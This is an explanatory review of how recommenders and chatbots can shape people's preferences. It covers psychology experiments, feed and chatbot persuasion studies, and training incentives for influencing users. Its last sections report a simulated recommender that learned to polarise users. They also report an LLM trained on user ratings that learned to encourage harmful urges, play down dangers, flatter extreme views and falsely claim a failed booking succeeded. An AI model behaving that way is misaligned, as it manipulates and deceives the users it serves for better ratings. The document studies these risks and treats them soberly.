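# AI Alignment When the AI Can Change People's Preferences

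## Why can an AI system not serve people's preferences without shaping them?

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to. Developers usually gather evidence of what people prefer, turn it into a score, and train a system to raise the score. This procedure assumes that people's preferences stay the same while the system learns to satisfy them. But preferences often change, for many reasons, and a system that picks someone's news or answers their questions every day can change them too.

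*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse if she later requests unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant can refuse, which holds her to her earlier wishes, or place the order, which ignores an instruction she gave for this very situation.

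Now suppose developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health raised her satisfaction more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. The assistant therefore soothes her, and Alice ends up eating badly, free of guilt and sincerely content. The assistant has done what its training rewarded most, but the Alice who gave the original instruction might find this outcome horrifying and call the assistant manipulative, while the later Alice would say that it served her well.

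### The basic terms

A preference here is a person's ranking of options at a given time, such as fast food over salad tonight. A value is a lasting standard by which the person judges both options and her own preferences, as Alice does when she worries about her health. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a "thin" concept because it covers which option a person ranks higher but not why. Health, beauty and honesty are richer concepts, and according to the paper, people work out their preferences from such values and from other reasons. Alice might order a burger because her view of what matters in life has changed or because she had a bad day at work, and the order alone does not show which.

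A new belief can change a person's choices just as a new preference can, so the two are easy to confuse. If the assistant convinced Alice that her condition was harmless, it changed her beliefs but may have left her concern for her health intact. Carroll and colleagues find it strange to count a change of belief alone as a change in what someone wants. They are inclined to treat passing states the same way, so that a person who doesn't want a second breakfast right after the first has not changed her tastes. They concede, though, that current methods of learning preferences from behaviour are bad at separating preferences from hunger, mood, bias and belief, all of which affect the estimate.

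That estimate is usually a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes numerically. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy by trial and error. The system acts and receives scores, and training shifts the policy toward whatever scored higher. The optimisation horizon is the number of future steps whose scores count. If the horizon is one step, only Alice's reaction to the present reply matters, but if it is a thousand, a reply that annoys her now can still raise the total score if it makes her easier to please later.

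Recommender systems, which select and rank posts, videos or products for each user, commonly base their scores on engagement, such as clicks. Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare answers and mark the better one, and developers fit a reward function to these judgments, then train the chatbot to give answers that the function scores highly. Fitting the reward function requires an assumption about how people choose. The most common one, Boltzmann rationality, is that the probability of choosing option *c* is proportional to exp(*β* · *U*(*c*)), where *U*(*c*) is the option's expected worth to the chooser and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Under this assumption, people's mistakes vary randomly around a worth that already exists.

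### Why some influence is unavoidable

Any system that helps a person choose has to make some options more prominent than others. A ranking has a top, a form has a default, and an answer to "what should I have for dinner?" mentions some dishes and leaves out others. The legal scholar Sunstein writes in *Nudging and Choice Architecture* that "Choice architecture cannot be avoided." Choice architecture is the way options are presented to people, and Sunstein counts even the weather and custom among the things that nudge. Which options are available also matters. *Expanding the Nudge* gives the example of vending machines in subway stations. Without the machines, nobody there needs to choose between sweets, and people form the preference once the machines are installed. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) extend the argument to AI. They argue that tools direct attention toward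 some features of the world and make some actions easier than others, and that over repeated use this changes what people want, so no design is neutral.

Putting the salad first may change what Alice wants as well as what she picks. A sceptic could object that it only directs her attention and leaves her preferences alone. That would be true if people's preferences were already formed, but psychologists have gathered a good deal of evidence that many are not.

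At the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered gamblers pairs of bets. In one typical pair, the safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. When the gamblers had to choose, they split about evenly. When they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put the higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. In his 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic attributes this reversal to how people handle the two tasks. They set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward imprecisely, but they give more weight to the odds when they choose.

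The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the result away by designing a study to address thirteen possible objections, but the reversals persisted. The problem also occurs outside gambling. In a road safety study that Slovic also reviews, 67% of respondents chose the one of two programmes that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would favour the programme that saved more lives.

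This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure preferences and then serve them. Clicks, ratings and pairwise comparisons are different ways of asking what someone prefers. They may well produce different rankings from the same person, and no neutral method can settle which ranking is right. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking is an intervention. The effect has limits, however. Preference reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like restaurant dinners instead of money, and they disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic applies the constructive view to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Alice probably knows how she takes her coffee, but she is much less likely to have decided how much pleasure now she would give up for better health at seventy, and people bring both kinds of question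 to an assistant.

Choosing an option can also make a person like it more. Since 1956 psychologists have studied this by having participants rate some items, choose between two of them, and rate them again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's to fall. Chen and Risen exposed a flaw in this design in 2010, and Izuma and Murayama (2013) complained in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* that researchers were still using it. Ratings are imprecise, so a person who gives two posters the same rating may already like one slightly more. The choice reveals this preference, and if the later ratings reflect it too, they will differ even though the person's liking hasn't changed. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies that had corrected the flaw, with 2,191 participants, and still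 found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). Johansson and colleagues (2013) found a similar effect when they led participants to think they had picked faces they had in fact rejected. In a second round, the participants chose those faces more often. So when an assistant proposes a dish and Alice accepts, accepting may slightly increase the liking that the system then records.

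An AI system can still shape people's preferences by saying nothing. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2019) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that when some news stories carried the warnings that platforms attach to disputed stories, readers judged false stories without a warning to be more accurate, as if somebody had checked them. This is an effect on beliefs, but a similar effect on preferences seems likely. If an assistant comments on some of Alice's meals, she may take its silence about the others as approval.

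### Side effects, rewarded influence and intended influence

Measuring a system's influence on someone requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing, and define influence as any difference from how the person's preferences would have developed under that policy. An absent system has no influence by this definition, but a silent one may have some, as the news warnings suggest, because people interpret the silence of a system they know is there. This makes "doing nothing" hard to define for a chatbot already in daily use, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is difficult to specify in practice.

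One way the assistant can influence preferences is as a side effect. Suppose it lists the nearest restaurant first, that restaurant sells burgers, and after a year Alice has come to like them. Her new taste is a side effect because the assistant's score depended on distance and would have been the same if she had kept disliking burgers.

Now suppose the score depends on how pleased Alice is. Alice is easier to please when she isn't worried, so training favours replies that stop her worrying. Training then rewards influencing her, even if nobody at the company wanted or noticed it. Carroll and colleagues say there is an incentive for influence only when *every* best-scoring policy changes the person's preferences from what they would be if the system took no action. If even one best-scoring policy leaves her preferences alone, training may still produce a policy that changes them, but the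 objective does not require it.

Intended influence requires someone who wants to change people's preferences. A burger chain might want customers to crave burgers, and a clinic might want patients to enjoy vegetables. Developers already optimise systems for purchases, engagement, learning outcomes and emotional well-being. Carroll and colleagues observe that this requires no special theory, since developers can simply reward the outcome they want, but think it is much harder to stop a system from causing unwanted changes as a side effect.

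People confuse these cases because the result can look the same from outside. A survey can show that Alice's tastes have changed, but not whether training rewarded the change. Determining that requires examining the reward function and the horizon, and to establish intent, one has to find out what the people in charge knew and wanted.

A side effect is also harder to distinguish from a choice once someone can predict it. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, imagine a cafeteria manager, Carolyn, who can predict what customers will take under any layout, including the one that would result if she did nothing. Her successor, James, finds a layout nearly identical to hers that untrained staff created by accident, sees its effect, and keeps it. They argue that customers have as much, or as little, reason to complain about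 James as about Carolyn. A novice called Bill, who understands the effect of only one arrangement, is different because he could have avoided using what he knew. On this reasoning, a company that has measured how its recommender changes users' tastes, and leaves the ranking as it is, can no longer call the change an accident. Critics of nudging would resist this argument because they see a moral difference between surroundings that happen to influence people and surroundings arranged to do so.

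### How much the argument proves

Ivanković and Moles accept that surroundings always influence choice, but they say this is only "trivially so". Carolyn can lay out the food to maximise profit, at random, to promote what she thinks best for the customers, or to promote what they think best for themselves. She has to pick some layout, but that doesn't mean she must pick a paternalistic one, and the fact that every layout has effects gives no reason to prefer any of the four. Similarly, a company can't justify a compulsive video feed just by pointing out that all design influences people.

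Influence also varies greatly in size. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested whether merely choosing an option makes it more attractive when real money is at stake. They first paired each target lottery with one that was plainly worse or plainly better, so that one group chose the targets and the other rejected them without learning anything about their own tastes. Everyone then chose between each target and a new lottery. Among the 586 people in the analysis, those who had first chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times out of 8 on average, and those who had rejected them 6.02 times. This suggests that choosing changes preferences little when people can see exactly what they are getting. It does not refute the pooled result of Enisman and colleagues, since the first choices involved no dilemma and the lotteries had clearly stated odds and payoffs.

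How long preference changes last varies just as much. In experiments by Simon and colleagues (2008), people's preferences shifted as they reached a decision, but the shifts had faded after a week, and in one experiment within 15 minutes. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which participants still rated the holiday destinations they had chosen more highly three years later, but only if they had made the choice themselves rather than on a computer's instruction. None of these experiments involved a system that adapts to one person over months, so we can't infer from them a limit on what such a system could do.

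Many people would like an assistant that has no influence on them. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users. Some asked for a neutral or unbiased system, which is difficult to supply even in principle, because respondents who named a bias to avoid named politically opposite ones. Others wanted the AI to "leave the decision to the human", which is much more practical. An assistant has to list Alice's options in some order, but it does not have to press her toward one or keep raising the subject until she gives in.

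Which influence to allow and how to limit the rest are still open questions, and Alice's case raises three problems. When her earlier and later wishes conflict, someone has to decide whose preferences count, even though the assistant may have helped produce the later ones. Someone also has to decide which influence is acceptable. Telling Alice what is in a burger presumably is, but flattering her out of her worries may not be. Even after settling both matters, developers would still need to control the incentives so that training does not reward the assistant for making Alice easier to please.

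## How much do recommenders and chatbots change what people want?

Most of the effects researchers have measured are small, and few experiments measured what people want. Many instead measured attitudes, which psychologists define as a person's overall like or dislike of something, such as a party or a policy. Attitudes depend on both beliefs and what the person cares about, so an experiment can show that someone could be persuaded without showing that any preference changed.

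Researchers often express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations typically moves someone in the middle of a group past about 4% of the others, and a shift of 0.2 moves them past about 8%.

### Experiments that changed the feed

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. In one experiment they replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. In others they removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. People saw noticeably different content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, call these null effects robust.

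In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suspected that switching off a feed algorithm might not undo the effects of switching it on, including any effects on users' attitudes. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned active US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

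Among the roughly 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one made people more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy priorities and current events. It made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points more likely to view the Ukrainian president negatively. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected which party people identified with, or affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one.

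Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in which accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. These users still see the activists' posts after returning to a chronological feed, so the algorithm's influence continues after it is turned off. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) raises a similar objection to the Meta experiments and adds that a chronological feed still contains posts that other people found through an algorithm and shared. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is plausible but not certain, because people who started on the chronological feed had actively chosen it and may differ from other users in ways the researchers did not measure.

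The outcomes in this experiment mix preferences with beliefs. Ranking policy areas by priority is close to stating a preference, while judging whether an investigation is acceptable depends heavily on what a person believes about it.

Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to change people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The extension reordered, removed or added posts according to one of five rankings, which favoured, for example, compassionate and curious posts, or posts likely to interest supporters of both parties. The analysis covered 9,386 people, including 2,729 who kept the platforms' own rankings. Across the five alternatives, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations.

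That effect would move someone in the middle of the group past only about 1% of the others. It also amounts to 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth toward the parties. The gap in warmth toward the parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so Stray and colleagues equate the effect with undoing two and a half years of growth. They found no effect on empathy toward the other side or on support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, which probably diluted the effect. In an earlier experiment on X that Stray and colleagues review, Piccardi and colleagues lowered the rank of polarising posts for ten days and found a similar change of 2.1 degrees.

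In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that one-sided recommendations changed what people watched and for how long, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. They built a website resembling YouTube, filled it with recommendations from the real one, and showed 8,883 people videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the four experiments, people chose what to watch from either a balanced set of videos or a set that mostly agreed with the video they had just seen. In the fourth, the researchers assigned sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects of long exposure or effects on small, vulnerable groups. They also report that when researchers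 nudged the recommendations of more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users toward balanced news, the users watched more of it, but their attitudes did not detectably change.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The Meta experiments took an algorithm away from people who had already built their networks with it, whereas the X experiment found its effects when it switched one on for people who had been using the chronological feed. Opinions about recent events are also easier to move in seven weeks than party loyalty. Which posts people see also matters. X's own algorithm left affective polarisation unchanged, but Stray and Piccardi selected posts for their likely effect on it. An effect as small as 0.027 standard deviations is also very hard to detect, and only two of the five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested had a statistically significant effect on polarisation individually.

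None of these experiments tested whether people came to want more of what the feed gave them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) comes closer, with an experiment on a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign.

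Luo and colleagues think the campaign helped the platform serve users' existing taste for celebrity videos rather than giving them a new one. The recommender, they suggest, had underestimated how much some users already liked such videos and therefore rarely showed them any. The campaign made it show them more, users responded, and the system adjusted its later recommendations. Weeks of extra viewing could also have strengthened users' tastes. Viewing records alone are poor evidence of whether this happened, since people watch more in either case. This is a general difficulty with using engagement to measure preference change.

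### Chatbots that argue and assistants that suggest

A chatbot can answer a person's objections one by one, which a feed cannot do. The largest test of this is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), who ran three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The experiments measured attitudes by asking participants how far they agreed with a political statement. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and telling it how to persuade raised the effect by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added much less. The methods that made models more persuasive worked largely by getting them to supply more information, but also made them less accurate. A month after the conversation, participants retained roughly 36% to 42% of the initial shift.

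If information accounts for most of the effect, much of this persuasion probably works by changing beliefs. Badouard (2026), in *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter*, interprets the laboratory research similarly, attributing chatbots' influence mainly to how they select and present information. Badouard also notes that, since the 1950s, sociologists have found that the media influence opinions mostly indirectly, through the groups people belong to. Experiments in which one person talks alone with a chatbot leave out those groups.

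In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked people about candidates, which is closer to asking about preferences. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points. But these voters may want the same things from a government as before and have new beliefs about who will deliver them. The effects also may not be peculiar to machines. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human-written content in experiments.

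Writing assistants can influence people without arguing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer. Their texts leaned toward that answer, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same pattern in two experiments with 2,582 people, most of whom did not notice the bias. Warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift.

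Williams-Ceci and colleagues also showed some participants the suggestions as ordinary text to read. Reading the suggestions had less influence than receiving them while writing, so new information cannot fully explain the effect. People who accept a suggestion may treat it as their own view, much as people come to like an option more after choosing it. But the surveys measured attitudes right after the writing task, so they don't show whether people still held those views a month later.

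### Chatbots that people confide in

The clearest evidence about preferences concerns whom people want to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 1,951 participants and a separate 28-day trial with OpenAI.

In the three shorter studies, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant, a stranger. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI. These people expected the AI to judge them much less than a human would, while people who chose a human expected more emotional support from a human. In the second and third studies, the researchers then assigned each person a partner at random, regardless of their choice, and the pair exchanged text messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Human and AI listeners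 received the same instruction to be supportive and empathetic. The analysis covers 944 people, excluding the listeners and everyone whose conversation failed.

Participants rated the AI's support clearly above a human's only if they had wanted an AI. Differences in the AI's replies do not seem to explain this, since another language model rated the replies as equally empathetic whether or not the participant had wanted an AI.

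Participants then said whom they would choose for a future emotional conversation. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The difference appeared both among people who had originally wanted an AI and among those who had wanted a human. Shi and colleagues call such choices path-dependent, meaning that earlier experiences influence later choices.

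Most of the gap between the two groups seems to come from people who warmed to a human stranger, and much less of it from people who came to prefer AI. About 68% of the people who talked to the AI had chosen an AI beforehand, and that share rose by only two or three points. Among people who talked to a human, the share choosing AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. The people in this group also found the stranger far less judgmental than they had expected. These before-and-after comparisons are rough because the two questions differed slightly.

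Participants' beliefs about the AI also changed. After five minutes with it, they rated its emotional support much higher than before, including those who had wanted a human. They may have wanted a supportive, nonjudgmental listener all along and changed their minds about who could be one, so new beliefs could entirely explain the recorded change in which listener they preferred.

A choice made minutes after a conversation might not last, so the 28-day trial tested longer use. Its 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice, and varied whether they used text or voice. On the first and last days, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human, so they could choose both.

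| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose an AI, start → end | Would choose a human, start → end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Participant's own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Across all participants, the share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Both changes are about 0.12 standard deviations. The groups started from different levels. After adjusting for this, Shi and colleagues still found a larger shift toward AI in the personal and free-choice groups than in the non-personal group. Only the personal group differed significantly from the non-personal group in the shift away from humans.

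This is fairly good evidence that the content of the conversations matters. It is weaker evidence about the effects of using AI at all, because the trial had no group without AI, and the non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people but analysed 981, because many left the study or failed to meet its requirements.

Shi and colleagues then looked for features of the conversations that predicted the change. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose an AI at the end. The odds nearly doubled for each standard deviation of extra validation. But people who were already warming to the chatbot may have told it more about their feelings and received more validation as a result.

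In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. They defined a sycophantic chatbot as one that actively affirms the user's views and reasoning. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

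People were generally still more inclined to seek advice from friends and family than from AI, but this gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group also reported being less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 points against 5.70, or 0.20 standard deviations), though they did not spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the AI raised participants' expectations of human company, because the sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives.

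In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants expect that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort (an effect of 0.18 standard deviations). These studies measured where people preferred to get advice, along with their expectations and satisfaction, but not whether friendship became less important to them. The main comparisons are with the neutral chatbot, so they estimate the effect of sycophancy rather than the effect of having a chatbot at all.

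Another 500 participants tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to.

### Evidence that people stay the same

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that preferences are stable. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote a few sentences about how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 530 of them returned and reread their statements, and 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that the statement still reflected their preferences. Over the same period, the share of these returning participants who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. If using AI quickly transformed what people want from it, one would expect more of them to disagree with what they had written.

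The figure is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. Showing people their own words encourages them to agree, and 46.8% edited the statement when they had the chance, though usually only a little. The share asking for personalised guidance also rose significantly, from 42.2% to 49.8%. The question covered only how AI should behave, so someone could give the same answer in both years even if their politics or friendships had changed considerably.

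Kirk and colleagues trained models on the ratings that participants had given to actual conversations in 2023, then had the returning participants compare these models with a standard model not trained on those ratings. The models trained on the ratings were more sycophantic and tried harder to form a relationship with the user, and participants rated replies with these traits more highly. So even if people's stated wishes hold steady, a developer who relies on ratings may build a model that affects its users in the way Ibrahim and colleagues describe.

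Longer use does not always increase dependence either. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up a 2024 experiment in which 89 people used a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others carried on as usual. After five weeks, the daily users reported more attachment to the AI, but neither group reported more dependence. Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 of these people a year later. Those who had reported stronger motives for using AI, such as escape or company, now had more trouble controlling their use, especially if they turned to AI to manage their feelings. The follow-up was observational, so it cannot show whether the AI caused the trouble or whether people already likely to develop it were drawn to AI.

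### What these designs cannot show

None of the main experiments used an established scale of values. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends several to AI researchers, including questionnaires on basic human values such as openness to change. Without such scales, the results remain ambiguous. A participant in the OpenAI trial who now prefers to discuss personal problems with ChatGPT may value human closeness less than before, or may value it as much as ever and find the chatbot easier to reach. To tell which, researchers would have to measure values before the trial, after it and again long after it ended.

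Most studies are also short. The re-ranking experiment lasted up to six months. Most of the controlled chatbot studies that Mitchell and colleagues list lasted three or four weeks, and the longest lasted twelve. PRISM-X spans two years but compares people only with their earlier selves, so it cannot separate the influence of AI from everything else that happened to them. Long trials are hard to run because people drop out, and those who remain know that researchers are reading their conversations, which may change how they talk. Researchers can instead simulate users over long periods, and they have used simulated users to study how systems learn manipulation in training. But a simulation is weak evidence of how real people's preferences develop.

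A mean shift of 0.1 standard deviations could come from everyone changing slightly or from a few people changing drastically, and most of these studies were too small to identify such a minority reliably.

A comparison group unaffected by AI is the hardest thing to find. The no-chatbot group in the sycophancy trial had no assigned conversations during the three weeks, but its members still live among people who use AI. Feed experiments have the same problem, because someone with an altered feed still sees posts by people whose own feeds have not changed. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's ranking at once, since users would share less hostile material and professional creators would adapt, but their experiment could not test this.

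Researchers could recruit people who have not yet used AI and follow them for years, but few such people may be left. In the PRISM-X sample, the share who had never used a language model fell from 19.4% to 2.1% in two years.

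## When does training reward a system for changing people?

Most of the measured effects on people are small, but training can favour even a small effect if it raises the score. Suppose a recommender system is scored on the share of clicks it predicts correctly. Its score rises if it learns more about what its users like. The score also rises if the users become easier to predict, for instance because a steady supply of outrage has led people who used to read all sorts of news to click on little else. The score therefore doesn't favour understanding people over changing them.

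### How an incentive can stay hidden

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. A recommender, for example, may drive away unpredictable users or change the interests of those who stay. Either can raise its accuracy, but only the second changes anyone's preferences. Such shifts can also be desirable, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and prevents the predicted crash.

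Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is *present* when a behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would learn to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the learner actually does. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. Being present is a weaker condition than the one Carroll and colleagues set for an influence incentive.

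Many recommenders may be safer than their scores suggest because their incentive to influence users is hidden during training. If each training update uses only the error on the current click, it does not reward the system for driving away unpredictable users, even though doing so would make later clicks easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues built two small tests of how easily a change in the training procedure reveals such an incentive.

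In the first test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers drawn from Gaussian distributions centred on zero. It is scored on squared error, so predicting zero for both minimises the expected error at each step. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and then lets the system predict the first number perfectly. This lowers the total error over time if the first number's variance is above 0.25.

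Ordinary training passed this test because each update reduced only the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. It trains many copies of a system at once and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that happens to predict above 0.5 has an easier task by the time the copies are compared, so it scores well and the procedure duplicates it. With large populations, the systems often learned the bad prediction, even though the error measure had not changed.

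The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past choice. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now but gains it a full point at the next step, so constant cooperation earns more than constant defection. Training optimises only the current step's reward, so the agent should defect. Ordinary training again passed the test, but population-based training with large populations often failed by producing agents that cooperated.

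Looking further ahead explains only some of the failures, since others occurred even when the procedure compared the copies after every step. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago and is collecting the benefit, so cooperation looks better than it is. Krueger and colleagues confirmed this with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards. With no population and a one-step horizon, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Designing a system to be short-sighted therefore does not guarantee that it behaves that way.

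One remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner gives up accuracy now for a later benefit, that benefit goes to whichever learner comes next, so the first gains no advantage when the learners are compared. Context swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to its level under ordinary training in both tests, although with ten learners and the shortest interval, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

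In a simulated news recommender, showing users a topic always increased their interest in it, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Users' interests and the mix of users were therefore certain to shift, and the experiment tested whether population-based training would increase that shift. Accuracy rose faster with population-based training, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The extra shift appeared only at accuracies above 60%, which suggests that weak learners could not learn to improve their results by changing users. A company could thus end up with a system that changes its users more by adopting a better tuning method, even if it still scores the system the same way.

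### Recommenders that plan ahead

Krueger and colleagues studied learners that were supposed to be short-sighted. But developers often choose reinforcement learning for recommenders because they want today's recommendation to take later clicks into account, which means the incentive to change users is no longer hidden. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) analysed this case with a causal diagram in which a recommendation can change a user's interests, the interests affect later clicks, and the clicks determine the reward.

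They call user tampering "learnable" if a system can raise its expected reward through this chain. A system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' interests. This definition does not require judging whether the change was good for the user, but applying it directly requires a comparison with that other world, which researchers can build only in simulation.

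Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning recommender on five simulated users, each of whom received 30 articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Some research suggests that exposure to opposing views can harden people's positions, and the simulation included this effect. An article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles later.

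With left-wing users, the trained system mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles for the first quarter of the session, and the clicks revealed what kind of user each one was. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked but which polarised them. It then spent the second half collecting clicks on left-wing articles. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. The centrist user, whose interests the system could not usefully shift, got articles that matched those interests. The system went through the same three phases with users it had not been trained on.

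A much cruder policy, which chose at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most-clicked source, earned a similar total reward. Avoiding the tampering would have reduced engagement only slightly, yet the system learned to tamper in repeated training runs. The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find and use this kind of influence where it exists. It is weak evidence about real platforms, because Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed the polarising effect, and experiments with real feeds have mostly found small changes in attitudes.

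### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

Training can reward a chatbot for influencing users even over a short horizon, because its reply can affect users before they rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the effect of training on such ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training, and trained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings, and each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges.

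| Situation | What tended to earn good ratings | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user in a therapy-like chat is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs | Support for the urge | To encourage it and leave out the dangers |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | To claim success or discourage the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To play down the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
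| A user asks a politically charged question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Only some of them involve changing what people want. In the therapy and political conversations, the model mostly encouraged desires and opinions that users already had, and in the booking conversations it lied about whether a booking had succeeded. The advice to undecided users comes closest to Alice's case, because there the model earned better ratings by changing what people chose. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic, because the simulated users who took the harmful action always had a good experience.

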